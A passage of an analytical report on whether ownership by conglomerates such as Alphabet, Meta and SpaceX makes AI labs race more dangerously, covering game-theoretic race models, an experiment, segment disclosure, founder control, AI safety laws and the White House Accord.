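*e*^(−*H*) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*).

*H* is the danger that accumulates over the whole period, so *e*^(−*H*) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that time. If all *N* labs go at the same speed, each contributes equally to *H*. *T* is the month in which the lab finishes, and *r* is the monthly discount rate. Π is the commercial prize for the winner, *p* is the lab's chance of winning it, and *B* is what the lab keeps whether it wins or not.

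If one of three evenly matched labs waits a month, discounting reduces its expected earnings by 0.25%. Its chance of winning also falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, a relative drop of 5%. Because the prize makes up half of its expected earnings, this drop reduces them by another 2.5%, for a total loss of 2.75%.

If all three labs waited, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise by some percentage *V*. Each lab produces a third of the danger, so a lab that waits alone gains *V*/3. It waits only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, so *V* must be at least 8.25%.

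A rule that made all three labs wait together wouldn't change any lab's chance of winning. The labs would lose only the 0.25% from discounting, so the rule would be worthwhile whenever *V* was at least 0.25%, compared with a threshold 33 times as high for a racing lab.

For any number of labs, the racing threshold is

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value and κ, which is 0.075, measures how much each month's lead improves a lab's odds. The threshold rises with *N* because each lab counts a smaller part of the danger it causes and has more rivals to take the prize from.

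| Situation | Threshold for waiting a month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
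| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose the value of κ that would make three racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. So the model isn't evidence that labs will race this fast. The 69 months come from its estimate of how much more slowly the same labs would go if they agreed on a pace together.

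If the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the assumed probability is below about 12%, the labs don't choose to spend half of their computing power on research at any value of κ. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume that labs go at full speed.

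The common rule in the table would also require the labs to almost stop capability research for nearly six years, and it is hard to imagine any of them accepting that. The best rule that delays them by at most 12 months would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

The effect of adding labs looks more reliable than these exact sizes. The table is based on the assumption that a new lab leaves the industry's total danger unchanged if every lab keeps the same speed. When Gan instead assumed that each new lab adds its own full share of danger, individual labs sometimes slowed down as others joined, but the total risk still rose with each additional lab, from one to five.

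By inference, a subsidy can make the race more dangerous by keeping a lab in it. SpaceX's purchase of xAI may have done this, if xAI counts as a serious contender and would otherwise have closed, but xAI might have found money elsewhere. Meta's lab is a clearer case, because it has never depended on outside investors.

### Owners with more to lose

A catastrophe large enough to destroy the AI industry would probably destroy Google Search and Starlink too, whichever lab caused it. In Gan's model, a parent's other businesses would therefore work like a larger *B*. One of Gan's sensitivity tests reduces the prize's share of the industry's value from a half to a quarter, which has the same effect as tripling *B* for all three labs. In that test, the labs spend 8% of their computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

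A parent company may also have more to gain from winning the race. In another of Gan's tests, equivalent to tripling the prize, the labs spend the maximum 95% on capability research and the probability rises to 81%. Google's rush to launch a chatbot after ChatGPT fits this case, because the prize included keeping its search business.

In the model, how careful a company is depends on how the prize compares with what the company would keep if it lost. AI could replace web search but not rockets or satellite internet, so by this reasoning, SpaceX should be more careful than Google. Neither xAI's record before the merger nor SpaceX's since suggests that it is, perhaps because Musk's own views outweigh the incentive.

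*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives less reason to hope that owners with more to lose will be more careful. It models a race in which the winner takes almost everything and a catastrophe hurts all competitors. Making the catastrophe worse widens the range of conditions in which companies deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it, because a company that held back would still share in the disaster and would also give up the prize. Well-designed private liability deters them in this model.

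This suggests that lawsuits and fines would restrain a parent company more reliably than its general exposure to an industry-wide disaster, because it can avoid lawsuits by being careful but can't prevent a catastrophe at someone else's lab.

One careful parent company would also reduce the risk much less than a common rule for all labs. In Gan's main example, if one lab slows to the pace set by the common rule, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

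In Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' more optimistic model, rivals slow down too if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, and a government project that put safety first would have a similar effect. Gan finds that rivals instead respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small compared with *B*. A patient parent could afford such a commitment, but rivals might not believe it because headquarters can reverse its own decisions.

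### Seeing a rival stop

Labs that would all prefer to stop may keep racing if they can't see one another do it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can each stop development permanently. The danger ends only when both have stopped. In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate β, and γ measures how strongly customers prefer the more advanced product. With the other values Fudenberg and Koh use, two evenly matched firms stop no later than the time *t* at which

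β + γ/2 = 0.2*e*^(0.4*t*).

The left side is how fast a firm's profits grow if it keeps going while its rival stands still. The right side is the rate at which disaster arrives, which increases as the technology advances. If β is 0.3 and γ is 1, the firms may continue until *t* is about 3.5, whereas a firm whose rival had made no progress would stop at about 1.9. The disaster rate is 0.8 at the later point and 0.43 at the earlier one, so rivalry can almost double the danger the firms are willing to accept.

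That result requires each firm to see immediately when the other stops. If there is a delay, a firm that stops loses customers to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues until the rival stops too. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Both eventually stop if the delay is short enough, but each tries to make the other stop first. On average, they overshoot the limit by an amount at most proportional to the delay.

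Suspicion makes this worse. Both firms race until disaster when each thinks its rival is likely the kind that never stops, whereas two reasonable firms will probably manage to stop if trust is high. At middling levels of trust, faster news can do harm at first, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can pause and restart AI development. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and there is a risk of disaster whenever AI gets ahead of it. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms advance at full speed, and safety research moves at 60% of that speed. Keeping pace with safety research then slows profit growth by 4 percentage points, to 6% a year. If racing would bring a constant risk of disaster above 4% a year, both firms would be better off slowing down together.

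The firms may race anyway. If their strategies depend only on how advanced each firm and safety research are, racing is the only stable result when the risk is low, and going slowly is the only stable result when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, so a parent company would help by paying for safety research that its rivals could also use. But even very fast safety research doesn't guarantee restraint, because two firms that expect each other to race may still do so.

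Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can keep new abilities hidden for a while before releasing them, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. By inference, a subsidy could make this problem worse in several ways:

- A lab that pays its bills by selling models has to release them, which shows rivals what it can do. A subsidized lab can keep a stronger model in-house for longer.
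- A parent can move chips between its lab and its other products, so rivals can't easily tell a real halt from a reassignment.
- Rivals know that an independent lab may run out of money. They have less reason to expect this of a lab with a rich parent, so the fear that it will never stop is more believable.

The first of these is a matter of degree, since OpenAI and Anthropic also have stronger models than the ones they sell.

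A subsidy could also make it easier for a lab to publish its discoveries. Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule because none could get ahead. A company that earns its money elsewhere loses less revenue by publishing, and Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. But Gan's result requires every lab to publish everything immediately, because a lab that publishes late or holds some findings back still has a lead to protect.

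### Releasing a model before testing it

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when competition makes companies release AI too early. In its model, two firms can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. A firm that releases an unsafe product now pays for part of the harm and then withdraws the product. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

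The table applies their setup to an invented case and shows one firm's expected profit. A safe product earns $1 billion in each of two periods if it is the only one on the market. An unsafe product costs its maker $5 billion, or $2.5 billion if two firms share the market. There is a 72% chance that both firms' products are safe, a 12% chance that neither is, and an 8% chance for each firm that only its product is safe. Testing a product for one period always detects whether it is unsafe, and the first firm to release keeps 80% of the market.

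| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test first | $440 million | $224 million |
| Release now | $456 million | $340 million |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested products, and each expects to earn $340 million instead of the $440 million it would have earned if both had tested.

If the first firm to release kept only 70% of the market, neither firm would want to release early alone, but each would still do it if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. The belief that the other firm is about to release is enough to start it, even if releasing early alone brings no real advantage.

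The cost of an accident also affects whether firms test before release. If an unsafe product cost its maker $7 billion, both firms would test first, even with the 80% advantage. If it cost only $3 billion, because the firm couldn't pay more, a firm would release immediately even without a rival. By inference, having a rich parent makes early release less likely if the parent must pay for the harm in full, but more likely if only a poor subsidiary is liable.

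A parent company with many customers may also lose less by arriving second. Google can put a late model in front of everyone who uses its search engine, and Microsoft can add one to its office software. That should make them more patient than a lab that has to win each customer separately. Google still wasn't patient with Bard in early 2023, plausibly because it feared missing out.

Competition can also make firms too slow to release products. Choi and colleagues find that when products are likely to share the same flaws and tests are poor, each firm may wait to see what happens to the other's product. A subsidized lab is well placed to do this because its parent can cover its expenses in the meantime. It would lose little by waiting, but its rivals would still be testing their products on the public.

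### Falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired participants in a simple race and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

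Each Unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback, which applied if the player won or tied. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Both preregistered predictions failed. People in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60% group, and people's appetite for risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then explored what did predict them, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

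The rival's behavior was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the other player had just done so. The effect of a player's position was less clear. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and disappeared in an analysis that excluded each player's first move. A lead didn't have this effect among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data show, because the evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness is stronger than the evidence that falling behind causes it.

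The experiment also differs from competition between AI labs in important ways. The participants weren't running companies, the risk fell only on the person who took it, and neither player was richer than the other. If labs do behave similarly, a subsidy could reduce the danger by helping a lagging lab catch up, or increase it by pushing one lab so far ahead that the others take more risks.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is large. This argument covers only the leader, and the labs behind it may react differently. It also no longer describes the industry well, because the leading American labs are now close together.

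Askell and her co-authors, who were then at OpenAI, also listed conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety. One is that a company doesn't lose too much if it cooperates and its rivals don't. A rich parent helps here, because it could fund its lab through a delay that competitors didn't match.

### Outlasting rivals

A subsidy can also reduce the number of labs, if a rich parent drives out rivals that can't afford to lose money for as long. Bolton and Scharfstein described how this can happen in a 1990 theory of predatory competition. Investors often can't tell whether a company did badly because of its managers or because of bad luck, so they protect themselves by refusing more money after poor results. A competitor with plenty of cash then has a reason to cause those poor results, for example by selling below cost, because investors will cut off the company's funding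 and force it out of the market.

Suppose a parent company loses $3 billion by selling its lab's models too cheaply, and an independent lab that has to match the price also loses $3 billion. If the independent lab's investors then refuse it the $20 billion it needs for its next model, the parent has removed a competitor for $3 billion. Investors could prevent this by committing to fund the lab regardless of its losses, but then they could not withhold money from managers who were actually performing badly.

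Boutin and co-authors found a pattern consistent with this in a 2013 study of business groups (sets of companies under common control) in France. Fewer new firms entered markets where the existing companies belonged to cash-rich groups. The difference was larger where outside finance was likely to be hard to get. Cash-rich groups might have been in markets less attractive to newcomers, but that wouldn't easily explain why access to finance mattered.

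Rich parent companies probably have not deterred the leading independent labs. Investors kept funding OpenAI and Anthropic even though Alphabet and Meta have had far more cash for years. Rich parents are more likely to have discouraged smaller companies from ever starting, so nobody has heard of them.

If parent companies did drive labs out, the race might become safer. In Gan's example, going from four racing labs to two reduces the probability of catastrophe from 81% to 53%. Conduct that worries competition authorities could therefore reduce the danger from AI, though fewer companies would control the technology.

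The price war itself could be dangerous, however. A lab that will be worth nothing unless it wins has no *B* to protect. In Gan's three-lab example, such a lab would wait a month only if *V* were at least 15.75%, almost twice the usual threshold. A price war also favors the labs with the richest parents, which aren't necessarily the most careful.

### When a parent supplies its lab's rivals

Parents of AI labs also support rival labs. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, and its June prospectus said it would look for similar contracts, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*. SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. At the full rate, Anthropic's rent is more than four times that.

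We can infer that this contract has opposing effects on the race. SpaceX earns money from the chips whether or not Grok beats Claude, so it has less need to win. But the rent also helps pay for Grok's development, and the chips help Anthropic advance faster. Both labs get further than they would have without the deal, which makes the race more dangerous in most of these models.

Alphabet's position is different because it owns part of a rival. If Google DeepMind loses to Anthropic, Alphabet still gets its share of Anthropic's success. Gan's model doesn't include such stakes, but adding one is straightforward. If there are three equal labs and the owner of one has a 13.4% stake in another, the stake Google held when Anthropic went public, the first lab's threshold for waiting a month falls from about 8.3% to 6.8%. Most of the fall comes from the owner having more to lose in a catastrophe,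 and a small part from it having less to gain by beating the rival.

The effect is modest and appears only if Alphabet's executives take the stake as seriously as their own lab. Google's earlier support may have had the opposite effect by helping Anthropic become a serious competitor. In Gan's table, adding a third lab raises every lab's threshold from 5.0% to 8.3%, about twice the change the stake produces. Anthropic can now raise money without Google, so selling the stake wouldn't undo that effect.

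A company that rents chips to a rival can slow it down by taking them back. SpaceX can end its contract with Anthropic at short notice, although it would lose the rent unless it found another customer. SpaceX could end the contract to make Anthropic stop something dangerous or to let Grok catch up, and outsiders might not be able to tell which.

Suppliers could also help labs see whether a rival has stopped training. A company that rents out data centers can probably tell that a customer's largest training run has ended before the customer announces it. Anthropic rents from several companies, though, so each sees only part of what it is doing. SpaceX might notice its own chips go idle while the training continued on Google's or Amazon's.

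## What can investors and regulators see and enforce inside a conglomerate?

Outsiders can't tell from the accounts of Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX how much each company spends on AI safety. US accounting rules don't require companies to disclose the figure, and even a deep cut would be tiny beside the parent's profits. Shareholders who learned of a cut couldn't do much about it, because founders hold most of the votes in all three companies. Regulators have more power, especially in Europe, but the fines in American AI laws are very small for companies of this size.

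### Who decides what a company reports

Investors learn about the businesses inside a conglomerate mainly from its segment reports. American companies prepare these under ASC 280, an accounting standard from the Financial Accounting Standards Board. A business is generally a segment if it has its own results in the internal reports that the company's top decision-maker, usually the chief executive, regularly uses to judge each business and allocate money. The company must report a segment separately if the segment makes up at least a tenth of the group's revenue, profits or losses, or assets, but may combine similar segments.

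This gives headquarters a lot of discretion. If the chief executive doesn't get regular results for the AI lab, the company doesn't have to publish any. A lab that does research for other divisions and sells little may not count as a segment, since the standard leaves out departments that earn no significant revenue.

For each segment, the company must report revenue, a measure of profit and, since 2024, any significant expense that its top decision-maker regularly sees. Safety spending could appear separately only if the decision-maker regularly gets figures for it and the amount is large for the segment. Otherwise the company can include it in research and development. An independent lab doesn't have to disclose its safety spending either, but its investors know that nearly all its costs come from developing and selling AI.

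### Where the AI costs appear

| Parent | Where most of the lab's costs appear | What else the same figure includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | "Alphabet-level activities," outside the segments | Some head-office costs, fines and legal settlements |
| Meta | Family of Apps segment | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
| SpaceX | Super Intelligence segment | The social network X, data-center rentals, Cursor |

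Alphabet's segments are Google Services (search, YouTube and other consumer products), Google Cloud, and Other Bets, which includes the self-driving car company Waymo. Alphabet reports the cost of developing general AI models outside these segments, under "Alphabet-level activities," which lost about $10.5 billion in 2024. This category also includes some fines, so if the loss shrank, investors couldn't tell whether Alphabet had fewer safety researchers or had paid fewer fines.

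Alphabet can also move costs between reporting categories. In April 2024 it announced that teams building AI models at Google Research, then part of Google Services, would join Google DeepMind. Their costs moved to Alphabet-level activities, which made Google Services look slightly more profitable.

Meta reports financial results for only two segments, Family of Apps and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. Investors know that Reality Labs lost $19.2 billion in 2025, but they have no such figure for Meta Superintelligence Labs.

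SpaceX reveals more than either, since AI is one of its three segments. But its latest quarterly filing divides the segment's revenue into only two parts, which EconoTimes gives as $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from everything else. At the full contract rate, Anthropic's rent for computing power accounts for $3.75 billion of the larger figure. That leaves about $3.3 billion for Grok, Cursor and SpaceX's other computing customers, and outsiders can't tell how much of it came from Grok. The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter, found that the prospectus SpaceX filed in May gave no figures for Grok subscriptions, for sales of xAI's models to software developers, or for how much of SpaceX's computing capacity was in use.

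More detailed accounts wouldn't necessarily help safety work, because investors are more likely to demand cuts when they can see a loss. In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter urging Meta to limit its spending on virtual worlds to $5 billion a year. If Alphabet published Google DeepMind's full costs, some shareholders would probably demand cuts there too, and a safety team has no sales to justify its budget.

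### A $200 million cut

A company may also have to tell investors material facts that its accounts don't cover. In US law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company mustn't mislead investors about such facts, but it can often keep quiet about them. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over silence alone and must point to a statement that the silence made misleading. Vague statements, such as SpaceX's claim that it devotes significant resources to developing and testing its AI, are hard to prove misleading.

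Accountants often start by asking whether an amount exceeds 5% of profit. Suppose that Alphabet and Anthropic each cut $200 million a year from safety spending. The table compares this cut with Alphabet's results for 2025 and with Anthropic's for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four. Anthropic's results come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

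| | Alphabet | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $402.8 billion | $67.8 billion |
| Operating costs | $273.8 billion | $70.1 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $129.0 billion | −$2.3 billion |
| $200 million as a share of costs | 0.07% | 0.29% |
| $200 million as a share of profit or loss | 0.16% | 8.8% |

At Alphabet, a cut to safety spending would have to reach about $6.5 billion to pass the 5% mark, which may well be more than any lab spends on safety. At Anthropic, a $200 million cut easily passes it, mostly because the company is close to breaking even. As a share of costs, that cut is only about four times as large at Anthropic as at Alphabet and still far below 1%, so an investor in either company could easily miss it.

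The 5% test is a poor guide here because safety spending is meant to prevent rare and very expensive accidents. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, warned in 1999 that small amounts can be material. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court weighs both their probability and their size. Suppose the cut raises the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 4% a year, and that an accident would destroy half the lab's value if it were independent, but only 5% of a parent's value if it had a parent. The cut then lowers the independent lab's expected value by 1% and the parent's by 0.1%. Investors in the independent lab therefore have ten times as much reason to care, but only if someone tells them that the risk has doubled, and the managers who made the cut probably don't believe it has.

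### What Anthropic told investors

On November 10, 2026, nine days before it went public, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company meets it when one year brings as much progress as two years would have before, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it admitted that it had already noticed one only afterward, and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. By November 10, it had decided that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

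Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. The company had said it would soon publish more about the acceleration, but it seems to have told investors first. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, but investors can sue over a false statement about it in a prospectus, which gives them legal leverage over the company that the policy alone doesn't.

Anthropic's disclosure didn't say which future models it meant, though, or how much acceleration it expected or when. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had seen an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that its figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic kept some of its forecasts out of METR's published assessment because they might help competitors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO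 filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote very little about the risks to people other than investors. That focus fits the purpose of a prospectus, since securities law protects people who buy shares.

Google DeepMind's safety framework has thresholds for AI-accelerated research too. If a Gemini model reached one, Alphabet might argue that the event wasn't material to a company that earns most of its money from advertising. The argument would be weak for a change as large as a doubling in the pace of AI progress, but stronger for the smaller warning signs that come before it.

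Some of the difference is due to timing. When a company is selling shares, it faces stricter liability for omissions, and lawyers advise it to list every risk they can think of. SpaceX also made some unflattering disclosures in its prospectus, including the risks of Grok's "Spicy" mode. It will take a few years of ordinary annual reports to see whether Anthropic keeps telling investors more than Alphabet does.

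A parent also has to report less about who runs its lab. A listed company must file a notice within four business days when its chief executive leaves, so Anthropic would have to report Dario Amodei's departure. The rule doesn't cover a division head who isn't one of the parent's own top officers. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Alphabet probably didn't have to file a notice, although news about someone so well known gets out anyway.

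### Founders' votes

Before SpaceX went public, Elon Musk held 85.1% of the votes, so a proposal he opposed could have received at most 14.9%. At Meta, a proposal Mark Zuckerberg opposed could receive at most about 39%. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a narrow majority, so the other shareholders couldn't win unless one of the founders joined them. All these founders have a larger share of the votes than of the equity because their shares carry ten votes each.

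Meta's investors can see how much Reality Labs loses, but they can't outvote the founder. The division lost $13.7 billion in 2022, the year of Gerstner's letter. Meta laid off 11,000 people across the company soon after the letter, but Reality Labs' annual loss kept growing and by 2025 was 40% higher than in 2022. A safety team that lost the founder's support would have nobody else to turn to.

Anthropic's outside shareholders are also in a minority. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company," a status that exempts it from some stock-exchange rules on independent directors. Its trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), Sharma advises investors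 to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

Anthropic differs from the conglomerates in its legal purpose. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. This gives them better legal protection if they give up profit for safety. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a sufficiently large holding can sue to enforce the duty, so being harmed by an AI model doesn't give someone the right to sue under it.

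Shareholders can sue directors even when a founder's control prevents them from voting those directors out. Delaware courts allow such suits when directors made no real effort to monitor the company's most important risks. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed one against directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder, and other current and former directors agreed to a $190 million settlement in a suit over privacy failures.

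Such a suit would probably be easier to bring against an independent lab's directors than a conglomerate's. Food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, and AI safety is just as central to Anthropic. Alphabet's directors could say that AI safety is one of dozens of serious risks they oversee. SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas lets listed companies block such suits by shareholders who own less than 3% of the shares.

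### Which laws count the parent's revenue

Lawmakers in California and New York treated a lab and its parent as one company when they decided whom to cover, but not when they set the fines.

| Law | Does the parent's revenue affect who is covered? | Largest fine | Does the fine grow with the parent's revenue? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | $1 million per violation | No |
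| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | No; coverage depends on the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Probably |

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, including the revenue of every company that controls the developer or shares an owner with it. A new lab with no revenue would therefore have these duties from its first such model if Amazon owned it, while an independent start-up with the same model would be exempt from most of the law's duties. A parent also can't avoid these duties by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. The final version of the RAISE Act uses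 the same approach.

*The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft of a federal bill, defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary" or has one of two similar indirect links to it. Read literally, the definition leaves out a parent that owns its lab directly. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, but it could matter a good deal if Congress used the term to decide whose revenue counts.

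A $1 million fine under SB 53 is no deterrent to a conglomerate like Alphabet, which made that much operating profit about every four minutes in 2025. It isn't much of a deterrent to Anthropic or OpenAI either, so for these companies the law works mainly by making information public. A large developer may not make misleading claims about following its published safety framework. If it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Publication makes a weakened promise easier to spot but doesn't stop a developer from weakening it, and the law doesn't require a developer to publish its safety budget.

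European fines could be much larger, since 3% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue is about $12 billion. The AI Act applies the percentage to the revenue of a model's "provider" and doesn't specify whether that includes the provider's parent. EU competition law treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single undertaking, and in 2025 the EU's highest court applied this to the maximum fines for data-protection violations. The same approach seems likely under the AI Act, but no court has confirmed it. Counting the parent's revenue would barely change the maximum fine for Google, which earns almost all of Alphabet's revenue. It could raise the maximum fine for Grok's provider if that provider turned out to be a subsidiary of SpaceX.

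Because the percentage applies to the previous year's revenue, a fine would also be smaller relative to current revenue for a fast-growing lab than for a mature parent. Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. A fine in 2026 would be based on the much lower revenue of 2025.

The European Commission can also demand documents and test models itself, so it can see more than any investor. Companies can sign its code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Of these rules, the code comes closest to protecting a safety budget, because signatories promise that top management will ensure the people managing severe risks have enough staff, money and computing power. Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this promise. Meta refused to sign but must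 still obey the Act.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. They promised technical controls on their models, internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign it.

In December the companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each is to set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says these controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for the controls should be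 in place, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and Gan finds that it doesn't slow the race. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

When a lab has a parent company, the signatory is that parent or a larger company that contains it. The parent will therefore probably choose the auditor, and the committee will presumably belong to the parent's board. This could help a safety team that disagrees with the lab's managers, because the team's findings could reach directors who don't depend on the next launch. It would help less at SpaceX or Meta, where the founder can replace those directors.

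There is also good evidence that auditors are less honest when the companies they inspect choose and pay them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measured pollution. Auditors hired by the factories often reported readings just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Under the Accord, companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as the factories did. A conglomerate might have more influence over its auditor than an independent lab would, if the audit firm also hopes to sell services to the conglomerate's other divisions.

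### When the government needs the company

A parent answers to more regulators than its lab would alone. SpaceX needs licenses from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch rockets and from the Federal Communications Commission to run Starlink. Neither agency can simply refuse a license because of something Grok did, but a company that depends on so many officials has reason to avoid a scandal. Some parents are also under binding orders over earlier violations. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over privacy failures. The settlement also required an independent privacy committee on the board, regular outside assessments and quarterly certificates of compliance from Zuckerberg. The Accord has a similar design, but if Meta breaks its order, the Commission can take it to court.

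Facebook's shares rose on the day news of its $5 billion fine came out. Investors had expected worse, and the company could easily pay a fine that might have ruined a start-up.

European regulators have also considered looking beyond a single company when setting fines. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the European Commission might count the revenue of SpaceX and Musk's other private companies when calculating a fine on X for breaking EU rules on online platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. Senior American officials denounced even this as an attack on American companies, so a much larger fine on SpaceX would probably start a serious trade dispute.

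Governments also find it hard to punish a company whose services they need. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then reviewed the contracts and concluded that the Defense Department and NASA couldn't do without most of them. An independent AI lab is usually easier to replace, because a government agency can switch to another company's model faster than it can find another way to launch astronauts.

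Political influence isn't unique to conglomerates. New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final amounts. Investors in start-ups opposed the bill, as did large technology companies. Nolan reports criticism that the federal government's unpublished rules for testing AI models favor companies with access to Washington. The companies that reviewed those rules with the White House included OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Microsoft.

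In the United States, a parent company's size probably protects it more than it exposes it to penalties, because legal resources and political influence grow with revenue but the fines in state AI laws don't. EU law comes closer to making size a liability, at least on paper, but the EU hasn't yet shown that it will impose a very large fine for breaking AI safety rules.

Government pressure doesn't always favor safety. In early 2026, the US Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic later warned investors that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A lab with a parent company might be harder to punish if the government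 relied on the parent's other services. But the parent would also have more government business to lose, and it could order the lab to give in.

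## Can a lab's safety budget or mandate be protected from its parent?

A parent company can usually withdraw a safety budget or independent board it has promised its AI lab. DeepMind spent years seeking legal protection from Google and failed to get it. Regulators of power companies and banks have done better with ring-fencing, legal rules that keep a division's money or decisions out of its parent's reach. In one case, these protections held when the parent went bankrupt. But ring-fencing mostly stops a parent from taking money out of a division, and a subsidized lab also needs its parent to keep putting money in.

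### DeepMind's bid for independence

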